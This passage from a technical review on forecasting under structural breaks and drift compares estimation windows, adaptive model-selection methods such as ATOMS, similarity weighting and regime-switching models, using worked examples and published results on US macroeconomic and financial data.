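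The evidence against fixed windows comes from forecasts of the US economy. *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities* (Clark and McCracken, 2006) compared ways of handling breaks in vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict several series from the past values of all of them. The methods included different estimation windows, break tests and exponential weights. In later work that Eklund and colleagues quote, Clark and McCracken report that fixed rolling windows and exponential weights "consistently rank among the worst" across models, variables and forecast horizons, while averaging across models was among the best.

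Estimation noise may explain much of this. A VAR with three series and four past values of each has 13 coefficients in every equation. Estimating them on 60 quarters adds a forecast error of very roughly 13/60, or 22%, of the noise variance. With 200 quarters, that falls to about 6.5%. The short window therefore forecasts better only if it reduces squared bias by more than about 15% of the noise variance.

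In a companion paper, *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities* (2006), Clark and McCracken forecast output, inflation and interest rates from 1970 to 2005 using only the data available to forecasters at the time. One of their combinations averaged a VAR fitted on all the data with the same VAR fitted on the latest 60 quarters. The best method overall averaged a simple model of each series with a VAR that allowed for slow changes in the trend of inflation. Its average rank among 38 methods was 6.5, compared with 17.7 for the simple models alone.

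An equal-weight average of all 50 underlying forecasts beat the simple models for output and inflation in 1970–84 but ranked behind them in 1985–2005. Clark and McCracken still prefer averaging, mainly because a forecaster rarely knows what kind of instability to expect.

Simulations by Eklund and colleagues help explain why researchers disagree. The table covers the same single jumps and compares other methods with the 20-observation window from their test of monitoring. Errors are again relative to those of a model fitted on all the data.

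| Method | No jump | Jump from 0 to 0.8 | Jump from 0 to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 observations | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Latest 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, 5% | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Exponential weights, average of 10%, 20% and 30% | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Averaging over windows loses almost no accuracy when there is no jump, unlike using the short window, and it still achieves much of the gain when there is one.

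The best choice also depends on whether successive breaks add up. Eklund and colleagues simulated a level that moved by up to 1 unit in either direction about every ten periods, with the moves accumulating. The fastest exponential weights cut typical error to 0.38 of the full-history model's, the 20-observation window cut it to 0.41, and averaging over windows cut it only to 0.60. In other simulations, each break gave a model's intercept or coefficient a new value from a fixed range. Averaging and slow exponential weights then did best, and the short window often did worse than the full history. This is probably because accumulating moves carry the level further from its old values over time, while values drawn from a fixed range keep returning close to earlier ones, so old data stay useful.

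Rolling windows are therefore a reasonable choice for a simple model of a level that wanders. For a model with many coefficients and occasional moderate breaks, the evidence favors a longer history or an average over several windows.

### Choosing a window under steady drift

When a process drifts, there is no break date to find, but a similar calculation gives the best window. Suppose the level moves by c each period. The average of the latest N observations is centered (N + 1)/2 periods before the date to be forecast, so the added error is

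c²(N + 1)²/4 + s²/N.

The MSFE is smallest when N²(N + 1) = 2s²/c², so for long windows the best N is about the cube root of 2s²/c². With a noise variance of 1 and a drift of 0.1 per period, as in the earlier table of break timings, the best window is five or six periods. The MSFE is then about 1.29, compared with 2.0 for a forecast that repeats the last value. If the drift is only 0.01 per period, the best window is about 27 periods.

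For long windows, doubling the best length raises the added error by about two-thirds, while halving it raises that error by about 40%. A forecaster who is unsure of the best length should therefore lean slightly towards a shorter window, as long as the process is drifting.

Inoue and colleagues extend this reasoning to regressions whose coefficients change smoothly over time. They prove that the best window is proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the full history. This agrees with the previous result because they assume a fixed total change spread over the whole history. The drift per period, c, is therefore proportional to 1/T, which makes the cube root of 1/c² proportional to T^(2/3).

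That rule doesn't give the actual length, which also depends on the unknown noise and drift. Inoue and colleagues choose it in these steps:

1. Test whether the coefficients have changed. If the test finds no change, use all the data.
2. Otherwise, take a preliminary window from Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation and fit a regression in which the coefficients follow a straight line over time. Its endpoint estimates their current values.
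3. Fit the ordinary model on windows of different lengths, and choose the one whose forecast is closest to the forecast from those current values.

In one version, the search covers window lengths from 1.5 to 4 times T^(2/3), or about 36 to 97 months for the manufacturer's 120 months of sales.

Inoue and colleagues compared the method with a fixed window of 40 quarters, using US data for 1984–2014. In many of their models, it reduced the typical error in forecasts of output growth by 1.3% to 7.7%. It hardly helped with inflation, especially at short horizons, probably because the coefficients of the inflation models were more stable. It also did less well in the 2007–09 recession, when an extreme forecast error may have distorted the comparison. The method is designed for smooth change and has no special protection against sudden breaks, and its preliminary window still depends on how models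 performed in recent data.

### Why the best model can depend on the window

Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, derive the best window for ridge regression under steady drift. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which pulls them towards zero and makes them less sensitive to noise. Under simplifying assumptions, the error of a model fitted on the latest h observations, apart from the noise in the outcome, is

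B + (h + 1)J + ((h + 1)/2)²Q + V/h.

B is the bias from the penalty. V measures the estimation variance, and Q measures the squared speed of the drift, after allowing for the penalty. J measures the interaction between the bias from the penalty and the bias from the drift. For example, if coefficients have been shrinking over time, old data overstate them, which partly offsets the penalty's pull towards zero. J is then negative, and the best window is longer.

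If J is zero, the best h satisfies h²(h + 1) = 2V/Q, which for long windows gives

best h ≈ (2V/Q)^(1/3).

This is the same rule as for a drifting mean. Because of the cube root, the best window changes slowly, and eight times the variance only doubles it. Drift has a stronger effect because Q depends on its square, so making the drift eight times as fast cuts the best window to a quarter of its length. Song and Ding found this in a simulation, where the best window fell from 128 observations to 32 as the drift rose from 0.002 to 0.016 per period.

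The penalty also makes some drift less harmful. In another simulation, one coefficient drifted at the same speed in two settings. When its predictor varied a lot, lengthening the window from 16 to 256 observations reduced R², the share of variation that the model explains, from 0.57 to −2.37. A negative R² means the forecasts were worse than always predicting zero. When the predictor hardly varied, the same change raised R² from 0.60 to 0.67, because ridge regression had already shrunk that coefficient's influence.

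The same approach shows when a complex model should beat a simple one. A complex model can capture patterns that the simple one misses, but it often has a larger estimation variance and may also suffer more from drift. Write G for its advantage apart from these costs, and ΔV and ΔW for its extra variance and drift terms. Leaving out smaller terms, it has the lower error when

G > ΔV/h + ΔW × h².

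The right-hand side is large for short windows, where the complex model has too little data, and for long ones, where its data are too old. Suppose ΔV is 20 and ΔW is 0.00001. The right-hand side is then smallest at h = 100, where it equals 0.3. If G is 0.4, the complex model wins only with windows of 54 to 167 observations. If G is below 0.3, it never wins.

Song and Ding compared a linear ridge model with a more complex one that also included squares and products of the predictors. The complex model was never clearly better in 120 comparisons when the true relationship had no interaction between predictors, but it did better in 78 of 120 when the interaction was strong. With a strong interaction, a weak overall signal and gradual drift, it did worse than the linear model on windows of up to 64 observations and better from 128 onwards.

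They also forecast daily returns for 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. The table shows average R² for a random forest and for a ridge model whose penalty they tuned on recent data.

| Training data | Random forest | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 16 months | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Latest 64 months | 0.337 | 0.367 |
| All earlier data | 0.295 | 0.360 |

The random forest was slightly ahead with the shortest window and well behind with the longest. Here the more complex model did best with less history, the opposite of what happened in the simulation with weak signals. Complexity alone therefore doesn't determine how much history a model needs.

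The portfolio results are not strong evidence about forecasting share prices in general, because R² values near 0.35 are far above what forecasts of next-day returns normally reach. The reversal also did not appear in a second test, on individual US shares from 2021 to 2024. In that test, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, ranked first with every window, and average scores were slightly worse than the scores from always predicting zero. The exact formula for the best window applies only to ridge regression with equally weighted data. For trees and neural networks, Song and Ding can only bound the difference from a simpler stand-in model.

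A forecaster who fits every candidate model on the same number of observations may be choosing the model that happens to suit that number. It is fairer to compare combinations of model and fitting window, as Giacomini and White recommend, because each model can then be fitted on the amount of history that suits it. But this also multiplies the number of candidates, which makes it more likely that the winner did best by luck.

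## How much history should models be judged on?

Combining every model with every fitting window produces many candidates, and distinguishing between them takes a lot of validation data. A longer look-back supplies more data but may include years when a different model performed better. Han and colleagues developed a way to choose the look-back from the data, separately for each pair of models and without assuming a pattern of change. Capponi and colleagues built on it with ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection), which they released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026.

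Both methods score the models as they stand at the forecast origin. To test how a newly fitted ridge regression and random forest would have done three years ago, for example, the forecaster needs observations from that time that neither model has seen. The forecaster therefore has to hold out some observations from every past period, not only the latest ones. The look-back determines how many of these held-out observations count in the comparison.

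### Estimating the two costs

The gap is model 1's expected loss minus model 2's, so a positive gap favors model 2. For a given look-back, the estimated gap is the average difference between the two models' losses on the n held-out observations in that look-back. As before, two terms together bound the error in this estimate, one for limited data and one for stale data. Both depend on quantities the forecaster doesn't know, so the method replaces each with an estimate.

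The estimate of the first cost is a noise term:

noise = v × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 8M′ ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Here v is the standard deviation of the loss differences within the look-back, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and M′ is the width of the range of possible loss differences. With δ at 0.1, the first part is about 2.4 standard errors. The second part allows for rare, very large differences that may not appear in the sample, and it shrinks faster than the first as n grows.

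The cost of stale data is harder to estimate because it depends on how far the true gap has moved. The method looks for signs of movement by comparing each look-back with every shorter one. If the gap has stayed the same, the two estimates should differ only by noise. The method therefore subtracts both noise terms from the difference and treats anything left over as a real change:

stale-data cost = largest value, over all shorter look-backs, of |difference between the two estimated gaps| − both noise terms,

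or zero if that value is negative. Statisticians call this kind of comparison the Goldenshluger–Lepski method and use it to decide how heavily to smooth noisy data. The forecaster then adds the two costs for each look-back and uses the one with the smallest sum.

The table shows a comparison with three possible look-backs.

| Look-back | Estimated gap | Noise term | Stale-data cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
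| 4 months | +0.8 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 16 months | +0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 64 months | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The 4-month look-back has a stale-data penalty of zero because there is no shorter look-back to compare it with. The 16-month estimate differs from the 4-month one by 0.3, well within their combined noise of 0.9. The 64-month estimate differs from the 4-month one by 1.1, which exceeds their combined noise of 0.75 by 0.35. Its difference from the 16-month estimate also exceeds their combined noise by 0.35.

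The sum is smallest at 16 months, where the gap is positive, so the method picks model 2. With the longest look-back, it would have picked model 1. If every month has the same number of observations, model 1 led by about 0.57 on average in the 48 oldest months, which outweighs model 2's lead in the latest 16.

The method uses some stale data if doing so reduces noise enough. If the 64-month estimate had been −0.05, its stale-data penalty would have been 0.10 and its sum 0.25. The method would then have used all 64 months and picked model 1.

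### Why a gap is easier to estimate than a loss

If a change raises two models' losses by the same amount, the difference between their losses stays the same. A forecaster can therefore use data from before the change to compare the models, even though those data give a misleading estimate of either model's current loss.

Shocks that affect both models equally also cancel when the models are scored on the same periods and one loss is subtracted from the other. If each model's loss has a standard deviation of 3 and the losses have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the losses are uncorrelated, as when the forecaster scores the models on different data, that standard deviation rises to about 4.2, and estimating the average difference equally precisely takes ten times as many observations.

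For squared errors, the difference between the losses of forecasts f₁ and f₂ when the outcome is y is

(f₁ − y)² − (f₂ − y)² = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2y).

If the two forecasts are close, the first factor is small and the comparison has little noise. Han and colleagues use this to prove a stronger result for pairs of models. When the process has been stable over the look-back and at least one model is close to the best possible forecast, the extra error from picking the wrong model shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Estimating each model's loss separately would guarantee only 1/√n. With 100 observations, ignoring constants, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1.

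Comparing models in pairs also allows a different length of history for each pair. For example, two linear models may have kept the same ranking for a decade, while a random forest overtook both of them last year. The two linear models could then be compared over the whole decade, but the forest could be compared with them only on data since it overtook them.

### From two models to many

Han and colleagues choose among many models with a knockout tournament, pairing up the candidates and keeping the winner of each pair until one is left. Ten models need only nine comparisons. But slightly wrong decisions can add up over the rounds, and 168 candidates would need eight rounds.

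ATOMS uses a different tournament. In each round it draws one model at random, called the pivot, and compares it with all the other remaining models. Only models that beat the pivot go through to the next round, and if none do, the pivot wins. On average, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whereas comparing every pair among 168 models would take 14,028 comparisons.

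This design limits how far mistakes can build up. Suppose the best model wrongly loses to the pivot. The pivot can then be worse than the best model by at most one comparison error. Every remaining model has beaten the pivot, so it can be worse than the pivot by at most one more. The final winner is therefore within two comparison errors of the best model, however many rounds follow.

### What the guarantee covers

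Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the chosen estimate is at most three times the smallest sum that any look-back could achieve. That sum uses the true error from stale data, which the forecaster never sees.

The proof has two cases. If the method picks a longer look-back than the ideal one, the two estimates differ by at most the error from stale data in the chosen look-back plus both noise terms. These terms are small, because otherwise the method would have picked a different look-back. If the method picks a shorter look-back, it lies inside the ideal one, so the true gap cannot have moved further within it than within the ideal one.

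After a single break, the method therefore does about as well as a forecaster who knew the date of the break and used only later data. Under steady drift, the best look-back follows the same rule as the best estimation window, and the method comes close to it without being given the speed of the drift.

Capponi and colleagues prove a similar result for ATOMS. A model's excess error is its squared error beyond that of the best possible forecast. The selected model's excess error is at most a constant multiple of the best candidate's, plus a term for the difficulty of choosing. That term is about as small as it would be if the forecaster had known the best look-back in advance. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding many models increases it relatively little. The constants are not specified, so the result describes how the error grows or shrinks but cannot be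 used to calculate next month's error.

Han and colleagues' proof assumes that the forecaster wants the best model for the current period and already has some data from it. Capponi and colleagues' proof instead covers choosing a model for a month that has not started, so its bound also includes any change after the forecast origin, which no method can detect in advance.

Capponi and colleagues measure the size of a change, V, as the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. They prove that a change of size V can leave an error of order V that no method can remove, even with unlimited data and the right type of model.

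The proof uses two futures that share the same past. Suppose one day in ten is special, and the outcome has been zero every day so far. From the forecast origin on, the outcome on special days is always +1 in the first future and always −1 in the second. V is 0.1 in both, and nothing in the history indicates which will happen. Forecasting zero on special days gives an average squared error of 0.1 in both futures. Forecasting +1 gives no error in the first and 0.4 in the second. Every possible forecast has an error of at least 0.1 in at least one of the two.

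Capponi and colleagues state this result for fitting a model, but the same reasoning applies to selection. If one candidate forecasts +1 on special days and the other −1, past data can't show which to choose, and the wrong one does 0.4 worse. This is a worst case, and many changes of the same size don't change the models' ranking.

### Tests on papers and apartments

Han and colleagues compared their method with fixed look-back windows on two real data sets. The first task was to estimate, for each of 200 weeks, the share of machine-learning papers on a preprint server that were about deep learning. The candidates were averages over the latest 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 weeks. The second task was to predict Dubai apartment prices from 211,432 sales between 2008 and 2023. The candidates were random forests and XGBoost models, each fitted on five different windows.

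| Look-back for choosing the model | Paper topics: excess squared error (× 1,000) | Apartment prices: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest period only | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method avoided the large errors that the wrong fixed look-back caused, though it was not the best on either data set. Always using the latest period would have worked well for apartments and badly for papers, and always using the longest look-back would have done the reverse. For papers, a fixed 64-week look-back had an error about 30% lower than the adaptive method's.

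The amount of data per period explains much of the contrast. The researchers held out only five papers a week for validation, so scores from a short look-back were mostly noise. The Dubai data averaged about 220 validation sales a month, enough to compare models on a single month. Prices also moved more abruptly than the share of deep-learning papers, so old sales were less useful.

Neither test involved forecasting. In both, the researchers split each period's data at random into fitting, validation and test sets, so the fitting data included observations from the same week or month as the test data. The results show how well the method handles outdated data, but they don't cover changes in the process after the forecast origin.

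### Forecasting the returns of 17 industries

In the main test of ATOMS, Capponi and colleagues forecast the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios, covering sectors such as food, oil and banking, from January 1990 to November 2016. The data began in September 1987. At the start of each month, they used 129 predictors to fit ridge regressions, two other kinds of penalized linear model and random forests. Combining the different model settings with six lengths of fitting window gave up to 168 candidates.

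In every past month, a random 20% of the trading days were used for validation and the rest for fitting. The results were averaged over 20 repetitions of the procedure, each with a new random draw. ATOMS chose its look-back for each pair of models, while three benchmarks always evaluated the same candidates on the latest 32 months, the latest 128 months and the full history, respectively. A fourth benchmark used five-fold cross-validation on the latest 36 months.

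The fifth was a regime-switching model, which assumes that each day belongs to one of two hidden states, each with its own linear relationship between the predictors and returns. The chance of switching from one state to the other stays constant. The table shows average out-of-sample R², the share by which a method reduced squared error compared with always forecasting a return of zero.

| Method | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
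|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Latest 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Latest 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation, latest 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

Over the whole period, using all history worked best of the fixed choices and the 32-month window worked worst, so recency alone was a poor rule for this task. At about four validation days a month, a 32-month window has only about 134 days for comparing up to 168 candidates, so many of the selections were probably due to chance.

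The last three columns cover recessions. Among the fixed windows, the short one did best in 1990, the medium one in 2001 and the long one in 2007–09. ATOMS beat all of them each time, but its lead over the best fixed window was only 0.002 in the two later recessions, which is too small to mean much. The 17 industries also went through the same three recessions, so they are not 17 independent tests.

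### Why recent data were not always best in a crisis

A longer look-back can work better than a short one even when conditions change suddenly. Share prices swing widely in a crisis, which makes comparisons between models noisier. If the standard deviation of the daily loss differences triples, the forecaster needs nine times as many days for an equally precise comparison. Capponi and colleagues point out that a longer look-back can make the comparison less noisy. It may also include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more closely than the preceding calm months do.

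The length of a crisis also affects how much crisis data is available for validation. The last recession in the table went on for 20 months, so by 2009 even a fixed look-back contained many months of it. In a five-month recession, most of the validation data have to come from before the recession began.

The 1990 recession is the only one in which ATOMS had a clear lead. By June 1990, the data covered less than three years, so the "medium" and "long" windows were identical and only a few months longer than the "short" one. From July, the extra months in the longer windows included October 1987, when US share prices crashed. The short window may therefore have done better more because it left out one extreme month than because it favored recent data.

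The crash may also help explain why ATOMS succeeded. A longer look-back usually has a smaller noise term, but including a very volatile old month can make that term larger. ATOMS may then leave that month out even without evidence that the gap between the models has changed.

The 1990 result also depends on the choice of dates and benchmark. The official US dating committee dates that recession from July 1990 to March 1991, so the test leaves out its last five months. Capponi and colleagues also report R² against a stricter benchmark, the average return in the period being forecast, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Against it, every method had a negative R² in 1990, including ATOMS at −0.019. Over the whole sample, ATOMS still had the highest R², at 0.041 compared with 0.034 for using all history.

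### The regime-switching benchmark

A model with explicit regimes had the worst overall result, although it might seem well suited to a market that alternates between calm and crisis. Its hidden states did correlate with the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, in most industries, but the correlations were modest, mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3.

Capponi and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts mainly to the fixed linear relationship within each state. They think a shortage of early data also contributed to the 1990 result. The model has about 260 coefficients for each industry, and fewer than 700 trading days were available when that year's recession began.

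The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the regime-switching model. The other linear models had penalties that shrink unreliable coefficients, but this one did not. Its failure is little evidence against a regime-switching model with a handful of predictors.

### How much the evidence can support

Compared with using all history, ATOMS raised R² from 0.043 to 0.049, a 14% increase, but reduced squared error by only about 0.6%. Small gains can still matter to investors. In simulated trading, ATOMS had an average monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.333 when the strategy weighted industries by predicted return and risk, compared with 0.303 for the best fixed window. In a simpler strategy that bought or sold each industry based only on the sign of its predicted return, the ratios were 0.359 and 0.354.

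The trading results assume almost no trading costs. Capponi and colleagues divide an annual cost of 0.04% by 252 trading days and charge the resulting daily rate on each unit of turnover. In the first strategy, ATOMS traded about 12 times the portfolio's value every month. If each trade cost 0.04% of its value, trading would cost almost 0.5% of the portfolio a month. The fixed-window strategies traded even more, so ATOMS would probably still rank above them, but it might no longer be profitable.

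All the R² values may also be too high. Some of the predictors are monthly figures that the researchers assigned to every trading day of the month. If those figures reflect returns from later in the same month, the models used information that investors would not yet have had. This would affect both ATOMS and its benchmarks, so it casts more doubt on the R² values themselves than on the differences between methods.

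The researchers drew the validation days at random within each month, so the models had been fitted on neighboring days from the same months, as in random cross-validation. This does not inflate the reported R², because the final test used only later months, but it may have led all the methods that used the validation days to favor models that fit past months too closely.

Both proofs also assume that observations from different periods are independent. When loss differences are correlated over time, the noise terms are too small, and the method can treat a run of luck as a change in the gap. If the correlation is 0.5 between differences one month apart and halves with each further month, the noise terms in the earlier example should be about 1.7 times as large. The stale-data term for the 64-month look-back then falls from 0.35 to 0.02. Its noise and stale-data terms add up to 0.28, compared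 with 0.52 for 16 months, so the method would use all 64 months and pick model 1 instead of model 2. Capponi and colleagues leave a version for dependent data to future work.

The researchers also depart from the theory by setting M′ to 0.001. In theory, it should cover the largest possible loss difference, which would have made it about 0.1 for the returns before 1990. They chose the smaller value because a few extreme days would otherwise have dominated the noise term. Han and colleagues set M′ to zero in their own tests.

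Even with M′ set to 0.001, ATOMS needs very strong evidence before it treats old data as stale. With 32 months of validation days, the second part of the noise term alone is about 0.00006. By comparison, the squared return on a day when an industry moves by 1% is 0.0001, and the gap between two reasonable models is usually a small fraction of that. ATOMS therefore probably kept a long look-back for many pairs, which would explain why its results were closest to those from using all history. Doubling or halving M′ made little difference, leaving the overall R² at 0.049 or 0.050.

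The evidence for ATOMS as a forecasting method comes from one data set, analyzed by the method's designers. The sample ends in 2016, before the pandemic and the steep rise in interest rates that began in 2022.

### Other ways to use old validation data

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a comparison similar to that in ATOMS to choose the fitting window. It keeps the longest window that shows no significant shift relative to any shorter one. This is closer to a break test than ATOMS is, because it rules out a window with a detected shift even if the extra data would remove more error from noise than the shift adds.

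Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate the current value of a changing quantity without choosing a window at all. They use wavelets, which split a series into an overall average and a set of differences at various time scales. With eight observations and the simplest wavelets, the latest value equals the sum of four parts:

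- the average of all eight;
- the average of the last four minus the average of all eight;
- the average of the last two minus the average of the last four;
- the last value minus the average of the last two.

The method sets each difference to zero if noise could explain it and shrinks the others towards zero. If only the first difference is large, the estimate is close to the average of the last four observations, much as if the forecaster had chosen a window of four. Baby and colleagues prove that this version matches the error guarantees of an earlier adaptive-window method. Any average of past values lags behind a trend, but more elaborate wavelets can follow it. To choose between two forecasting models, a forecaster could apply the method to the gap between them, but Baby and colleagues did not test this use in their experiments.

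*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) keeps all the validation data but gives recent data more weight. It uses rolling-origin evaluation with a fixed-length fitting window, and each run is called a fold. Unlike ATOMS, it refits the models in every fold and always tests them on later data. The forecaster sets the fold weights in advance, for example to decay exponentially with age.

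The trade-off in choosing how much history to use resembles the one between stale and limited data. In Baranovski's bound on the error from choosing the wrong model, the noise term is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That square root is 1/√K for K equally weighted folds and 1 if the latest fold gets all the weight. If weights fall by 10% per fold going back in time over a long history, it is about 0.23, as with 19 equally weighted folds. Equal weights minimize the noise term, but on a long, drifting record most folds come from conditions unlike the present.

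Baranovski tested equal weights, gradually declining weights, and putting all the weight on the latest fold. In fifty years of data on US earnings, the best single predictor of pay changed once, in 1983, from sex to education. Equal weights were slow to reflect the change. Using only the latest fold was the worst choice with small samples and the best with large ones, which fits the contrast between the paper and apartment data.

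The result was different for sixteen years of US flight delays. The best predictor of a delay changed with the seasons, so choosing by the latest fold repeatedly picked a predictor that was about to stop working. Equal weights did best when there were at least 250 flights a month. Declining weights were never the worst of the three options on either data set, so they are a reasonable default for a forecaster who doesn't know whether a change will last.

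## Can an older period that resembles the present be a better guide?

In Baranovski's test on US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. A forecaster preparing for January might therefore have learned more from the previous January than from December. More generally, forecasters can weight past periods by how closely they resemble the present instead of how recent they are.

An older period can be a better guide than a recent one only if its conditions return and the forecaster can tell which conditions hold now. Okuyama, Schaffland and colleagues give examples from psychology in *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025). People switch between sleeping and waking, so a person's own past contains many similar episodes. A student's decision to drop out of a mathematics course, which the paper treats as irreversible in the short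 term, has no earlier episode in that student's record, so the forecaster has to learn from other students.

### Weighting past dates by similarity

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2011), in *A similarity-based approach to prediction*, describe the basic method as a weighted average of past outcomes. Each outcome's weight is the similarity between the conditions at that time and those today. Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis (2020), in *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, measure conditions with a single "trigger" variable, z. With the bell-shaped curve they use, the weight on a past date is proportional to

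exp(−½ × ((z today − z then) / H)²),

where H, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose the manufacturer's orders have fallen by 4% over the past three months, and H is 2 percentage points. The table applies the formula to three past dates.

| Past date | Change in orders | Distance from today | Weight before scaling | Share of total weight | Sales growth that followed |
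|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ago | +2% | 6 | 0.01 | 1% | +1% |
| 5 years ago | −3% | 1 | 0.88 | 59% | −2% |
| 8 years ago | −6% | 2 | 0.61 | 40% | −3% |

The forecast is −2.4%, compared with −1.3% for a simple average of the three outcomes. The most recent date gets almost no weight. With a much larger bandwidth of 20, the weights are nearly equal and the forecast is −1.4%.

The method always produces a forecast, even when nothing in the past resembles the present. If orders had fallen by 20%, the closest date would be 14 points away, but it would get more than 99.9% of the weight because the others are even further away. The forecast would be −3%, as if that date were a perfect match. Before scaling, the weights would add up to almost zero, which shows that no past date is a close match. A forecaster should check this sum before relying on the result.

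Marcellino and colleagues use the weights to fit a regression, so its coefficients depend mainly on similar months. If z is the date, the same formula gives recent months the most weight, so weighting by similarity can be compared directly with weighting by recency.

The forecaster also has to choose the bandwidth, usually by picking the one that would have forecast the latest few months best. Marcellino and colleagues also try picking the one that did best in the past months most like the present, using those months as the validation data.

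### Similarity against recency on the same data

Marcellino and colleagues forecast 14 monthly US series one month ahead from 1980 to April 2017. The table shows mean squared forecast error (MSFE) relative to an autoregression that uses only the previous month's value and weights all past data equally. The trigger is the three-month change in the series itself. The last column shows an equally weighted autoregression that can also use values from earlier months.

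| Series | Recency weights | Similarity weights, tuned on latest 6 months | Similarity weights, tuned on 6 similar months | Equal weights, more past values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Unemployment | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Three-month interest rate | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Money supply (M1) | 1.59 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Consumer prices | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
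| Industrial production | 1.56 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Weighting by similarity did at least as well as weighting by recency for all six series, and tuning on similar months usually helped a little. But recency weighting often did worse than equal weighting, so it was a weak baseline. An equally weighted model with more past values added did better than similarity weighting for five of the six series.

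Marcellino and colleagues report that a similarity method had the lowest error for 10 of the 14 series. That count overstates the advantage of similarity methods, because the researchers tried about 40 versions of them, with different triggers and tuning rules, against about ten alternatives. Even the best versions differed significantly from the simple autoregression for only five series.

The choice of trigger is especially easy to overfit when a forecaster judges it on recessions. If a useless variable has an even chance of pointing in the right direction in any one recession, it has a one-in-eight chance of being right in all of three recessions. Among 20 useless and unrelated variables, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 93%. Marcellino and colleagues recommend a smoothed version of the series being forecast as the standard trigger, which leaves forecasters less room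 to search for a variable that fits by chance.

The improvements from letting coefficients change were generally larger in recessions, mainly for employment, unemployment and industrial production. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic forecasting in times of crises*, also found that matching the latest block of data to similar past blocks worked particularly well in the recession of 2007–09. But very recent data can also be valuable in a recession. In Marcellino and colleagues' test, a forecast that repeated the previous month's employment growth had a relative MSFE of 0.35 in recessions, compared with 1.12 over the whole period.

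Their simulations give a better idea of what similarity weighting can achieve when regimes recur. On simulated series that switched between two regimes, similarity weighting had a relative MSFE of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for recency weighting and 0.82 for a model designed for two recurring regimes.

### Inferring the current regime

That last model is a regime-switching model with hidden regimes, a type Hamilton introduced in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989). He applied his model to postwar US output and found recurring shifts between positive and negative growth.

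Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains the calculation with a simple version. US growth averaged 4.5% a year in official expansions, and an expansion continued into the next quarter 95% of the time. For illustration, suppose growth averages −1% in recessions, a recession continues 75% of the time, and quarterly growth varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecaster who was 90% sure last quarter that the economy was expanding then takes these steps:

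1. **Predict the regime.** The chance of an expansion this quarter is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 88%, which leaves 12% for a recession.
2. **Compare the new figure with each regime.** Growth comes in at −2%. A figure that low is about ten times as likely in a recession as in an expansion.
3. **Update the probabilities.** Multiplying each regime's probability by the likelihood of the new figure, and rescaling so that the two add up to one, raises the chance of a recession from 12% to 57%.
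4. **Mix the forecasts.** Allowing for another possible switch, the chance of a recession next quarter is 45%. The forecast is 0.55 × 4.5 + 0.45 × (−1), or about 2.0%.

If growth is −2% again, the chance of being in a recession rises to 89% and the next forecast falls to 0.8%. The estimate of recession growth can use data from every past recession, including those from decades ago.

Weighting each regime's forecast by its probability reduces the expected error from picking the wrong regime. Suppose two equally common regimes have known levels 2 units apart, and the forecaster is 75% sure which one holds. Choosing the likelier level adds an average squared error of 1, the same as forecasting the overall mean. Weighting the two levels by their probabilities adds 0.75.

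Recognizing the regime in time to forecast is harder than recognizing it afterwards. Hamilton reports that the model's recession probabilities have closely matched the official dates in real time, but the probability for each quarter also uses data from the next quarter, which a forecaster can't wait for.

Boot and Pick (2016), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, note that Markov switching models often describe the past well but forecast worse than simple benchmarks, as in studies of exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices. The regime-switching benchmark in the test of ATOMS also did badly. One reason these models forecast poorly is that, when the regimes are known, the standard forecast uses only data from the regime expected in the forecast period. Data from the other regime can still reduce noise, mainly when the two regimes differ little, just as data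 from before a structural break can.

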